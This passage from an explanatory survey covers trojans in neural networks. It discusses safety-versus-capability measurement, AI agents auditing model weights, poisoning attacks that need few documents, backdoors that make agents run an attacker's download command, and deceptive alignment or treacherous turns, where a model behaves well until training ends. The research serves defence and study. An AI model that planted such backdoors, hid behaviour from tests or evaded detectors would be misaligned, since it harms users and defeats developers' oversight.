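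Other trojans have changed ordinary performance even less. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared clean and trojaned versions of models that judge whether an image is safe to publish. Across three tests, the scores differed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that read text in images, such as scanned documents and receipts, the differences were about 0.002 or less. Small differences are expected, because an attacker wants the model to pass the buyer's tests. The smaller the difference, the less ordinary performance a defender can recover by removing the trojan.

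### Judging safety work by what else it improves

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as accuracy, reasoning and decision making in typical settings. They argue that raising general capabilities has a mixed effect on safety. A more capable model can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the whole model more capable may therefore not have reduced overall risk.

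Suppose model A scores 60 on a safety test and 50 on a coding test. One team turns it into model B, which scores 70 on safety and 50 on coding. Another turns it into model C, which scores 70 and 65. The second team's 15-point gain in coding is a capabilities externality, a gain in general capabilities as a side effect of safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B the clearer improvement. Without calling capabilities bad, they say that plenty of people already work on them, and that safety research should make models safer than they would have become anyway.

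Some well-known safety goals are hard to separate from general performance. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences partly to make them safer, but people prefer smarter answers, so this training can also make the model more capable. Making a model more truthful partly means making it more accurate. Improving general performance can also improve safety, as when pretraining makes a model both more accurate and more robust.

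Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to measure both how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it changes ordinary performance, such as accuracy on a standard set of photographs. Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it substantially without improving accuracy. Researchers who repair trojaned models already take much the same two measurements when they report attack success and clean accuracy before and after the repair.

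In a 2022 post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, Hendrycks and a co-author apply this standard to trojans. They judge that trojan research is unlikely to affect general capabilities, because most of it consists of developing attacks and defences. The attacks, they say, are too specific to transfer to anything else, and the defences are relevant to safety. The point about defences is weak, since preference training is also relevant to safety and they count it among the work that improves general capabilities. The same post gives a better reason in its discussion of anomaly detection, where most researchers try to get a better warning signal from a finished model. This doesn't change the model, so it can't make the model more capable, and the same is true of most trojan detectors.

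### Why trojan defence has little to pass on

A scan such as Neural Cleanse does not change the model's weights, so the model solves the same coding tasks as before. The information the defender gains about the model would not help anyone train a model that is better at coding.

Run-time monitors don't change the weights either. They only block or flag inputs, so they can lower the coding score but not raise it. Suppose a model solves 300 of 500 coding tasks, and its owner adds the monitor by Min and colleagues, which wrongly blocked about 15% of clean prompts for several models. If the service refuses every blocked prompt and the false alarms are spread evenly across the tasks, the model will solve about 255.

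Removal changes the weights, but it aims to turn the trojaned model G back into the clean model F, so F's performance is the natural ceiling. For Microsoft's trojaned versions of Qwen3.6-27B, that would be about 41 of the 88 Terminal-Bench tasks. Actual repairs often fall below this ceiling because they damage the model.

When a repaired model is more accurate than before, it is usually because the repair included extra training. If the same training also raises a clean model's accuracy from 92% to 94%, the developer could have achieved that gain without any research on trojans.

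Better trojan defences need not make a model better at coding because ordinary training rewards good performance on common inputs, while a trojan defence deals with inputs too rare to noticeably affect the average. Preference training doesn't have this separation, because the people rating an answer judge its helpfulness and competence together.

### Measuring the link across models

Arguments like these can mislead, and Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, set out to replace them with measurements. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the co-authors. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

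1. Collect the scores of many models on a range of capability benchmarks, and rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most from model to model. (The same calculation gives the direction v in spectral signatures.) This sum is a model's capabilities score.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and again by a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher is safer, and compare the two rankings.

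The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. With m models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give values around 0.

For language models, Ren and colleagues used twelve capability benchmarks that cover mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Among 26 chat models, the single capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. The correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%. The researchers count anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

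| What the safety benchmark measures | Correlation with capabilities |
| --- | --- |
| Calibration, by the Brier score | 95.5% |
| Recognising what is morally acceptable (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Calibration, by root mean square error | 20.1% |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
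| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on those just by training a larger model.

The two rows on calibration show how much depends on the formula. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score adds a second term, p(1 − p), where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. This term gives a perfectly calibrated model a penalty of 0.21 if it is right 70% of the time, and 0.0475 if it is right 95% of the time. The more accurate model therefore gets a better Brier score even when both are perfectly calibrated.

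A poorly chosen measure of trojan removal could have the same fault. Suppose two models solve 60% and 90% of ordinary tasks, and a defender completely removes a trojan from each. If they were scored by the share of triggered tasks they now solve, the second would score 30 points higher, although the two repairs were equally good. Attack success rate doesn't have this problem, because it would fall to the same level in both. Fidelity, TrojAI's measure, mostly avoids it by comparing each model with its own earlier state.

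Ren and colleagues say they left out trojans, transparency and anomaly detection because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Their results for neighbouring areas don't show how trojan defence relates to capability, since the results differed widely even within adversarial robustness. Resistance to small, deliberately computed changes in an image had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy, while performance on unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers had a correlation of 97.9%. They conclude that verbal arguments are a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability. That criticism also applies to the 2022 judgement about trojans, which rested on a verbal argument by one of the same researchers.

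Even if more capable models tended to be safer from trojans, that correlation would not show whether a better trojan defence makes a model more capable. To find out, someone has to apply the defence and measure what changes.

### A test still to run

Later studies have extended this work, but not to trojans. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. The link between safety scores and general capability can therefore depend on the metric, even within one benchmark. It can also depend on which models are tested, since the second correlation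 was 0.85 among the first nine.

*PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between how highly people rate a model's answers and how safely it behaves in situations that encourage it to misuse dangerous tools. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that benchmarks for the same capability tend to rank models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety property often don't. A result for jailbreaks or bias therefore may not hold for trojans.

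The raw material for a trojan study already exists. Reese and colleagues describe BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers several ways of planting trojans in language models, and mention an indication that larger models may be more vulnerable to some of them. A proper study would need two parts. The first would follow the method of Ren and colleagues:

1. Choose a few dozen open-weight models of very different ability, from several developers.
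2. Plant the same set of trojans in copies of each model, with triggers that work about equally often. Give other copies the same amount of harmless fine-tuning as controls.
3. Run the same detectors and repairs on all of them, with the same computing budget.
4. Correlate each model's capabilities score with how well the detectors told its trojaned copies from the controls, and with how much of the trojan's effect the repairs removed.

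Correlations between benchmarks are less reliable when fewer models are tested. If two rankings of m models are unrelated, chance gives correlations with a standard deviation of 1/√(m − 1). With 26 models that is 0.2, so a correlation of 0.4 is only two standard deviations from zero. With seven models it is 0.41, which explains how Wang, Han and colleagues could find a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models but 0.02 among 18.

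The second part would test the claim about coding directly. The researchers would apply each defence to clean and trojaned models, measure coding and mathematics before and after, and compare any change with the change from the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning. This would take many more attempts than the Microsoft comparison. If the model solves half of the tasks and the attempts are independent, measuring a change with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 20,000 attempts before and 20,000 after. The researchers could skip the experiment for a scanner that only reads the weights, because it leaves the model unchanged.

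### "Need not" is weaker than "cannot"

One working scanner is enough to prove that a better trojan defence need not improve a model's coding, though work on trojans probably can sometimes improve it.

Natural trojans are the clearest example. The objects that trigger them appear in ordinary inputs, so the bound k/n may not be small. The model that labels aerial photographs, for instance, has learned that schools have football pitches. If 20 of 1,000 test photographs show a pitch without a school, and the model labels 15 of them as schools, a repair that fixed all 15 would raise accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. It could also lower accuracy elsewhere, because a pitch is a useful clue when trees hide the school building. Which effect is larger depends on the photographs.

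Cleaning training data can also affect a model's general performance. Developers search for poisoned examples by looking for content that doesn't fit its label, and honest labelling mistakes can look the same. Removing those mistakes might well improve the model, but rare and difficult examples also stand out, and the model needs them. The spectral signatures method discarded far more clean images than poisoned ones, and accuracy hardly changed. A filter for poison isn't designed to find the examples that make a model perform worse, so any gain would be partly luck.

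Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a network produces its outputs, could matter more. Many trojan defences draw on it, including the probes for sleeper agents. In 2022, Hendrycks and the co-author wrote that it was having no impact on capabilities research, because its findings hadn't helped anyone improve a model. They made an exception for definitions broad enough to include the study of how performance grows with a model's size. But if researchers could reliably find the weights responsible for a hidden behaviour, the same skill would probably help them find the weights responsible for an ordinary fault.

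### Editing weights to raise a score

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT had a language model read and change another network's weights directly, without training it, a method they call weight-space programming. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports that this raised the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on the mathematics test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the model also became better at following instructions.

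The edit resembles some repairs for trojans. Let u be a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes repetitive text from normal text. In two layers, the AI agent took 64 columns of a weight matrix, here called W, and replaced them with

W − c · u · (uᵀW)

where uᵀW is the part of each column that lies along u. If c is 1, this deletes the direction u from those columns, as defenders have done with the direction in which a trigger changes an adapter's output. The agent used a c of 6, which reverses the direction and makes it five times as strong. So the same operation can suppress a payload or a bad habit, depending on which u the editor picks.

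Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, found that the unedited model had a bad habit of repeating itself until it hit its length limit, which happened on 93% of its answers to MATH-500. When it did finish, it was nearly always right. They therefore asked whether the edit had added new ability or only released what the model already had. In their reproduction, the edit raised the score from 7.6% to 51.7%. Switching off the model's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before it answers, raised the score to 48.6%, which is 93% of the gain, with no change to the weights.

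They then ran the unedited model 32 times on each of the 426 problems where it had got stuck in all four attempts, under eight changes to how it generates text. The edited model also solved some of these problems, and 97.7% of its correct answers were on ones that the unedited model had solved at least once in these runs. Results were similar on a set of school arithmetic problems. On a third mathematics test, switching off thinking recovered only 56% of the gain, and they could not rule out that the edit had added as many as eight problems to those the model could solve.

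Releasing ability that a model already had still counts as an externality, because a model that finishes its answers is more useful than one that doesn't. But the gain was large mainly because the model had an obvious fault, getting stuck in loops, that had a simpler remedy. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that tiny edits found by gradient descent also stop the loops. These results don't show that editing a few weights would make a model that already works properly much better at mathematics.

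Other researchers now test both uses of the technique side by side. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) introduces 152 tasks in which AI agents edit small language models, either to remove a trojan or to teach the model a new skill. The strongest agents completed some tasks of both kinds. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports weaker results. On its 42 tasks, leading agents could read small networks and write working ones, but could not yet repair language models. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* adds that an agent may find a successful edit by trying many candidates, without understanding the weights.

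Still, this is the best reason to expect capabilities externalities from trojan research. A general method for finding and changing the weights behind a behaviour would help people remove trojans, but it would also help people improve scores. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, researchers who publish such a method should measure both effects. A faster trigger search raises much less concern about capabilities.

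### Is there a line between safety and capability?

One could object that a coding agent that hands its user's passwords to an attacker is a bad coding agent, so removing the trojan makes it better at its job. That is fair in everyday language. Ren and colleagues describe a similar argument about robustness in general: self-driving cars aren't widely used because they aren't robust enough, so making them more robust makes them more capable.

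The objection shows that the word "capability" is vague, but the measurements don't depend on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika define general capabilities by performance on typical tasks, and a triggered input is by design not typical. Anyone who prefers a broader definition can still report separate results for inputs with and without the trigger. A repair that cuts attack success from 98% to 5% and leaves the coding score at 60% has made the attack much less successful without improving coding. The two kinds of input are harder to separate for natural trojans, where the same photograph can count as both triggered and ordinary.

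Researchers can also abandon good ways of measuring safety. Ren and colleagues note that researchers can agree to hold the model fixed when they compare safety methods, but that such agreements have been weak in the past. Early work on blurred and noisy images proposed measures that adjusted for a model's overall accuracy, and later work moved away from them. The same could happen with trojans if people began to compare whole products by how well they behave under attack. A developer could then rank higher by using a larger model and call it progress on trojans. This would be harder to do under a measure that compares each model with its own clean version.

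Some researchers also argue that they must advance capabilities to study the safety of advanced models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers can leave that work to others and study the resulting models. Trojan research has mostly worked this way, with researchers planting their own trojans in standard image classifiers and published language models.

### Trusted models and earlier deployment

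A defence can change how people use a model without changing the model's abilities. Companies that trust a scanner may give agents more access or start using them sooner. Suppose a company without a scanner would install 10 downloaded models, each with a 1% chance of containing a trojan, so it can expect 0.1 trojaned models. A scanner that catches 60% of trojans lowers the chance to about 0.4% for each model that passes. If the company then feels confident enough to install 40 models, it can expect 0.16 trojaned ones, more than it would have had without the scanner.

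Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this objection too. They answer that many companies clearly lacked credible safety efforts at the time, and that people should guard against a false sense of security in future. This is a rather weak answer to a real problem. Better defences could also bring in more customers, and some of the extra revenue would presumably pay for more capable models. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for trojans.

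The objection shows that a trojan defence can affect risk even when it leaves a model's abilities unchanged, but not that it makes the model better at coding. How much harm follows depends on whether buyers read too much into a clean scan. Zeng and colleagues advise companies to treat an audit as evidence rather than a guarantee, limit what an agent can reach, log its commands, and require a person's approval before it does anything with serious consequences. A company that follows this advice gives a scanned model no more access than the task requires, so a trojan the scanner missed can do less damage.

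## Do more capable AI systems help the defender or the attacker?

In the 2022 post that judged trojan research unlikely to improve general capabilities, Hendrycks and a co-author also considered whether improved capabilities affect trojan research. They knew of no effect of more accurate models on trojan attacks or defences. They thought more capable models might give researchers useful examples of hidden behaviour to study, but that this hadn't happened yet. This was a fair summary at the time, because most trojan research used image classifiers, which can't help researchers look for trojans even if their accuracy rises from 94% to 96%.

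Language models can now write and run analysis code, so defenders can use them to inspect other models, and attackers can use them to tamper with other models. Researchers have measured how easily language models of different sizes pick up trojans from poisoned data.

### AI agents as auditors

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether AI agents could find the trojans that their own weight-editing method plants. Anthropic's Claude Code had come up with the idea behind that method in February. They made 114 trojaned models from three open-weight models with 8, 27 and 31 billion parameters, 19 for each combination of model and trigger type. They also used 103 unedited public models, including the three originals.

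The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each audit was a fresh session on one model, limited to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but it had no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look. It had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

| Auditor | Models audited | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
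| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 trojaned | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 trojaned | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

The last column includes four audits that failed.

Opus nearly always gives an answer, but an "undetermined" result from Astra is stronger evidence that a model is clean than a "clean" verdict from Opus. Astra returned "undetermined" for 99.0% of the clean models and only 27.2% of the trojaned ones, so that result multiplies the odds of a trojan by 27.2/99.0, or about 0.27. A "clean" verdict from Opus multiplies them by 41.2/93.2, or about 0.44. A company that treated Astra's "undetermined" as a pass would therefore let through fewer of these trojans than one that relied on Opus's "clean".

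Both auditors rarely flagged a clean model. Astra did so once in 103 audits, so its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 4.5%. Even if the rate were 1%, and 1 in 1,000 models on a public hub carried a trojan of this kind, only about 1 in 14 of the models Astra flagged there would be trojaned.

Zeng and colleagues then studied how the AI auditors had recognised the edits, and turned two of the patterns into fixed formulas. Both formulas use the weights of neurons in the model's last block. Each of these neurons has three lists of weights, two that control when it responds and one that controls what it adds to the output. One formula flags a neuron if its three lists have an abnormal combined size for that block. The other flags a neuron if it ranks near the top or bottom of the block on each list. The researchers derived three more checks from their knowledge of the attack,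 such as whether a neuron's output aligns unusually closely with one token. They fitted a simple classifier to 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66, of which 35 were trojaned.

| Checks used | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two based on the AI auditors' work | 91.4% | 32.3% | 0.87 |
| Three based on knowledge of the attack | 80.0% | 9.7% | 0.97 |
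| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.98 |

The two checks that came from the AI auditors caught as many trojans as the full set of checks, but they also flagged almost a third of the clean models. Knowledge of the attack lowered this false positive rate, but a defender facing an unfamiliar attack wouldn't have that knowledge.

All the trojans came from one family of edits and three base models, so the trojaned models in the test set closely resembled those in the training set. The originals made up only three of the 103 clean models, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise the base models instead of the edits. The results also provide little evidence about detecting trojans planted through poisoned data, which change many weights slightly instead of a few weights a lot.

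AI agents have also planted working trojans by directly editing model weights. In one study of these attacks, Dabholkar and colleagues found that an agent inspecting only the weights flagged every trojaned model and no clean ones.

### Does a better auditor find more?

Language models' ability to read a network's weights seems to be recent. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers gave language models the raw weights of small networks that play simple video games and asked which game each network played. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, gave the same answer for 19 of 20 networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right.

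The researchers suspect that nobody set out to train this ability and that it came from general training on long coding tasks, but they can't confirm this because they can't see how the companies train their models. If they are right, a general gain in capability has given defenders a new tool, which is the kind of link Hendrycks and his co-author hadn't seen in 2022.

The same ability was much more limited on trojans. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text and told it that one had been poisoned. Astra could not run code. When the poisoning lasted for all of training, Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs. When the poisoning happened only in extra training at the end, it was right in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The difference makes sense because the extra training changed the clean model only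 slightly, whereas the model poisoned for all of training came from a separate training run and differed from the clean one throughout.

Astra also never found the trigger, and it misread the evidence even when it chose correctly. It noticed that some rare tokens had been trained in only one of the models and mistook them for the trigger. They probably came from the payload, which consisted of random tokens.

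The researchers then tested pairs of fine-tuning adapters. When the malicious adapter made the model lie or run scams all the time, Astra identified it in 23 of 32 pairs. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, identified it in 14, about as many as it would by guessing. But when the malicious adapter had a trojan and behaved normally until triggered, Astra was right in only 30 of 64 pairs, so an auditor that can detect constant misbehavior may still miss a trojan.

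Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave the auditor more help. In this set-up, a company trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version from a supplier, together with a brief that states what the fine-tuning should change. The audit has two steps:

1. A fixed script compares the two sets of weights and writes one page listing the tokens that the change affects most. It also notes how often clean fine-tuning affects the same tokens.
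2. A commercial language model reads the page, the brief and six example tasks, and decides whether the new version does anything relevant to security that the brief doesn't cover.

The trojan made a 270-million-parameter model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. The AI reader flagged 40 of 47 trojaned models, describing the change correctly each time, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the trojan, the reader flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. When the brief said that the company wanted the new address, it flagged only one. That last result is useful because a legitimate update and an attack can make the same change, and a detector that only produces a score can't tell them apart.

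A smaller open-weight model that read the same pages flagged none of the 47, so the reader's ability mattered a lot. But a short hand-written rule also caught 40 of the 47, with 26 false alarms compared with the AI reader's 7. Across a wider set of cases, the AI reader's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on pages that deserved a flag and on pages that didn't) was 92.8% and the rule's was 88.8%, a gap that chance could explain.

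Looking at outputs worked better than looking at weights. When Bulut gave the same AI reader a page comparing the two models' predictions on the six example tasks, the reader flagged 46 of the 47. Of 48 trojaned adapters, it flagged 41 from the outputs and none from the weights.

Bulut had designed the page around this kind of trojan, and the method did worse on other kinds. The reader missed all 12 trojans that changed a single character of the address. It caught only 2 of 16 models whose harmful rules had been suggested by a different AI model. Bulut also didn't test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

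### Poisoned data and model size

A more capable model is usually a larger one trained on more text. An attacker does not necessarily need more poisoned documents to plant a trojan in it, even though they make up a smaller share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents were enough for a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

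The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using a training budget efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained every combination three times.

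The payload was gibberish, which the model produced whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other payloads appear only after further training. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when there were 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

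The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the standard 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models probably learn more from each example, which would make up for the extra clean text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. When Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

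The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments didn't test whether a trojan planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a trojan that switched the model's output from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives later training. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts.

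With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a trigger made of ordinary-looking file paths succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. A rare string hidden in the prompt worked far less often, but its success rate also rose with model size, from 2.1% to 10.5%. These figures look high because a prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts works. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of about 8% would produce the 92.7% figure. However, an attacker whose trigger appears in many sessions needs only one success.

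Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison. A set of 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, hardly affected the agent, and the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. With 200 times as much poison, the same trigger worked on 20.0% of prompts in a comparable run. In the gibberish study, 250 longer documents totaling about 420,000 tokens made every model write gibberish. That result does not show that 250 documents can plant any trojan in any model.

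Other results also suggest that larger models are easier to poison. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues that reached this conclusion. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports a similar trend when models that write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, are fine-tuned on poisoned data.

| Study | Model sizes | How the poison varied with size | Result from smallest to largest model |
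| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 billion | Same number of documents, more clean text for larger models | 250 documents worked at every size |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion | Same share of the same amount of text | 13.1% to 92.7% with file paths, 2.1% to 10.5% with a rare string |
| *Semantic Consensus Decoding* | 0.5 to 14 billion | Poisoned fine-tuning | 78.6% to 94.2%, averaged over three attacks |

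Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results show the effect of size alone. In practice, developers give larger models more text. Souly and colleagues did the same, and the attack became neither stronger nor weaker as the models grew. But the web also grows as a source of training data, so an attacker who needs a constant number of documents has more places to put them.

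A defence can still work on more vulnerable models. The defence in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* kept attack success below 10% at every model size, and the extra computation it needed didn't grow with the model. Persistence is a separate problem, and in Anthropic's sleeper agent experiments, trojans survived safety training best in the largest models.

### Weighing the two sides

Trojans are also harder to find in larger models, where their traces in the weights tend to be fainter. AI auditors might face the same problem, but there is little evidence so far. Bulut repeated the audit on a model with 1 billion parameters, and the reader flagged 9 of 9 trojaned versions and 0 of 27 clean ones. The Microsoft auditors had some success with models of up to 31 billion parameters, probably because each edit was concentrated in a few neurons. A poisoned training set spreads its effect more widely,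 so success with edited models may not extend to poisoned ones.

How much an attacker gains from better AI also depends on how they tamper with the model. An attacker who edits the weights can buy access to the same auditors as the defender and check the trojaned model before releasing it, but one who poisons web pages can't, because they must act before the developer trains the model and don't know which auditor will examine it. The defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards, as Souly and colleagues point out. But the data poisoner benefits if the next model is larger and learns more from each example.

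As AI auditors improve, the defender can also rescan models already in use, though this helps less if an agent has already run the attacker's command.

No result yet shows that capability gains favour either side overall. To find out, researchers would have to test both sides as they improve together. They could have each of four generations of AI model plant trojans in the same set of networks, then have each generation audit all the results with the same budget. This would give 16 detection rates, one for each pairing of attacker and auditor. Progress would favour the attacker if detection rates fell as both sides advanced together, and the defender if they rose. The attackers would also need to see the auditor's verdicts and try again, which none of the audits by Zeng and colleagues, Dabholkar and colleagues or Bulut allowed.

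## Do planted trojans resemble hidden behaviour that a model learns by itself?

Many safety researchers who study trojans worry less about attackers than about the possibility that a model could learn by itself to behave well under test and badly later. It is hard to confirm whether an ordinary model has learned such behaviour, so they plant hidden behaviour in models and check whether their tools can find or remove it. How much they learn from this depends on how closely the planted behaviour resembles the learned kind.

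### The treacherous turn

Training on people's ratings improves a model's answers on average, but Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that it gives no good guarantee about the worst case. Suppose a model has picked up a goal that its developers didn't intend, and can tell when it is in training. Training would penalise the model for pursuing that goal and might change the goal, but the model can keep it by cooperating until training ends, and pursue it afterwards. Until then, it gives the same answers as an honest model and earns the same rewards, so training does not favour the honest one.

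Researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming, and the later change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Judged by its behaviour, such a model would count as trojaned, and the trigger would be any sign that testing has ended. A tester would struggle to supply that trigger, because the test would have to look like real use to the model.

In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and a co-author gave the risk of treacherous turns as the main reason to work on trojans. They considered these turns a significant source of existential risk and trojan research one way to start working on the problem.

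### A practice problem with a known answer

If a tool finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, either the tool missed something or there was nothing to find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) justifies studying planted behaviour on the grounds that when misbehaviour arises naturally, researchers often don't know the right answer and can't easily rule out other explanations. With a planted trojan, they know the trigger and the payload, so they can score the tool. Researchers call models with planted behaviour *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of other animals.

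Hendrycks and a co-author complain that interpretability research, unlike trojan detection, had no measures, although progress in machine learning depends on measurement. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, proposed fixing this by using trojans to test interpretability tools. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he called finding a trojan an interpretability problem and removing one a robustness problem. He also thought trojans were quite similar to deceptive alignment, since in both cases ordinary training and testing never include the inputs that cause the bad behaviour.

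In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 labels. Four responded to a small patch, such as a smiley face. Four responded to a visual style, such as a picture redrawn with the texture of jelly beans. The other four responded to an ordinary object, so the classifier might label a photograph containing a fork as "cicada".

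The researchers first tried 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer. They gave these tools images that already contained a trigger, which a real investigator wouldn't have. Most of the tools still struggled to beat a simple program that marks the edges of objects.

They then tried nine tools that generate images from scratch to push the model towards a chosen label. For each tool, 100 people looked at its images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time. No tool worked on the style triggers. TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst, though its inventors built it to find trojans.

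*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up to this study, a contest in which people tried to recognise recovered triggers. One entry beat the 49% record. The organisers also kept four triggers secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries named all four. Both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, but a model that became deceptive during its main training may have no clean version.

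### Objections to the analogy

Hendrycks and the co-author list three criticisms of trojan research, without answering them:

- Trojans might not generalise to real treacherous turns. Most of them just switched one label for another, while real hidden behaviour might be more complex, and even harder versions of the problem might not be enough.
- Real hidden behaviour might be easy to predict. Bad intentions might be visible in a model's written reasoning, and a model might find it hard to keep up a large deception.
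- Real hidden behaviour might be hidden very differently from anything a person would plant, in which case trojan detectors might not help.

The criticism that planted trojans only switch labels is somewhat weaker now that researchers plant trojans that make agents run commands or write insecure code. Unlike the other criticisms, the point about easy prediction implies that trojans could be harder to find than real deception. The most serious worry is that behaviour a model learns by itself may be hidden in a different place from a planted trojan, and making payloads more elaborate doesn't address this.

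In online discussions, some researchers have also argued that trojans are a poor model of deception because brute-force search finds the triggers too easily. They suggested planting trojans in systems that make long sequences of decisions, where a trigger can be long and complicated. The objection applies much more to image classifiers than to language models, whose triggers are already hard to search for.

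An imperfect detector can mislead developers who keep retraining until a model passes. Suppose 99 of every 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and the detector catches 90% of those and never flags an honest model. Out of 1,000 runs, 99 deceptive models and 10 honest ones will pass, so about 91% of the models that pass are deceptive. The developers have selected for models that evade the detector, even though no attacker was involved. They can partly address this by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for a final check.

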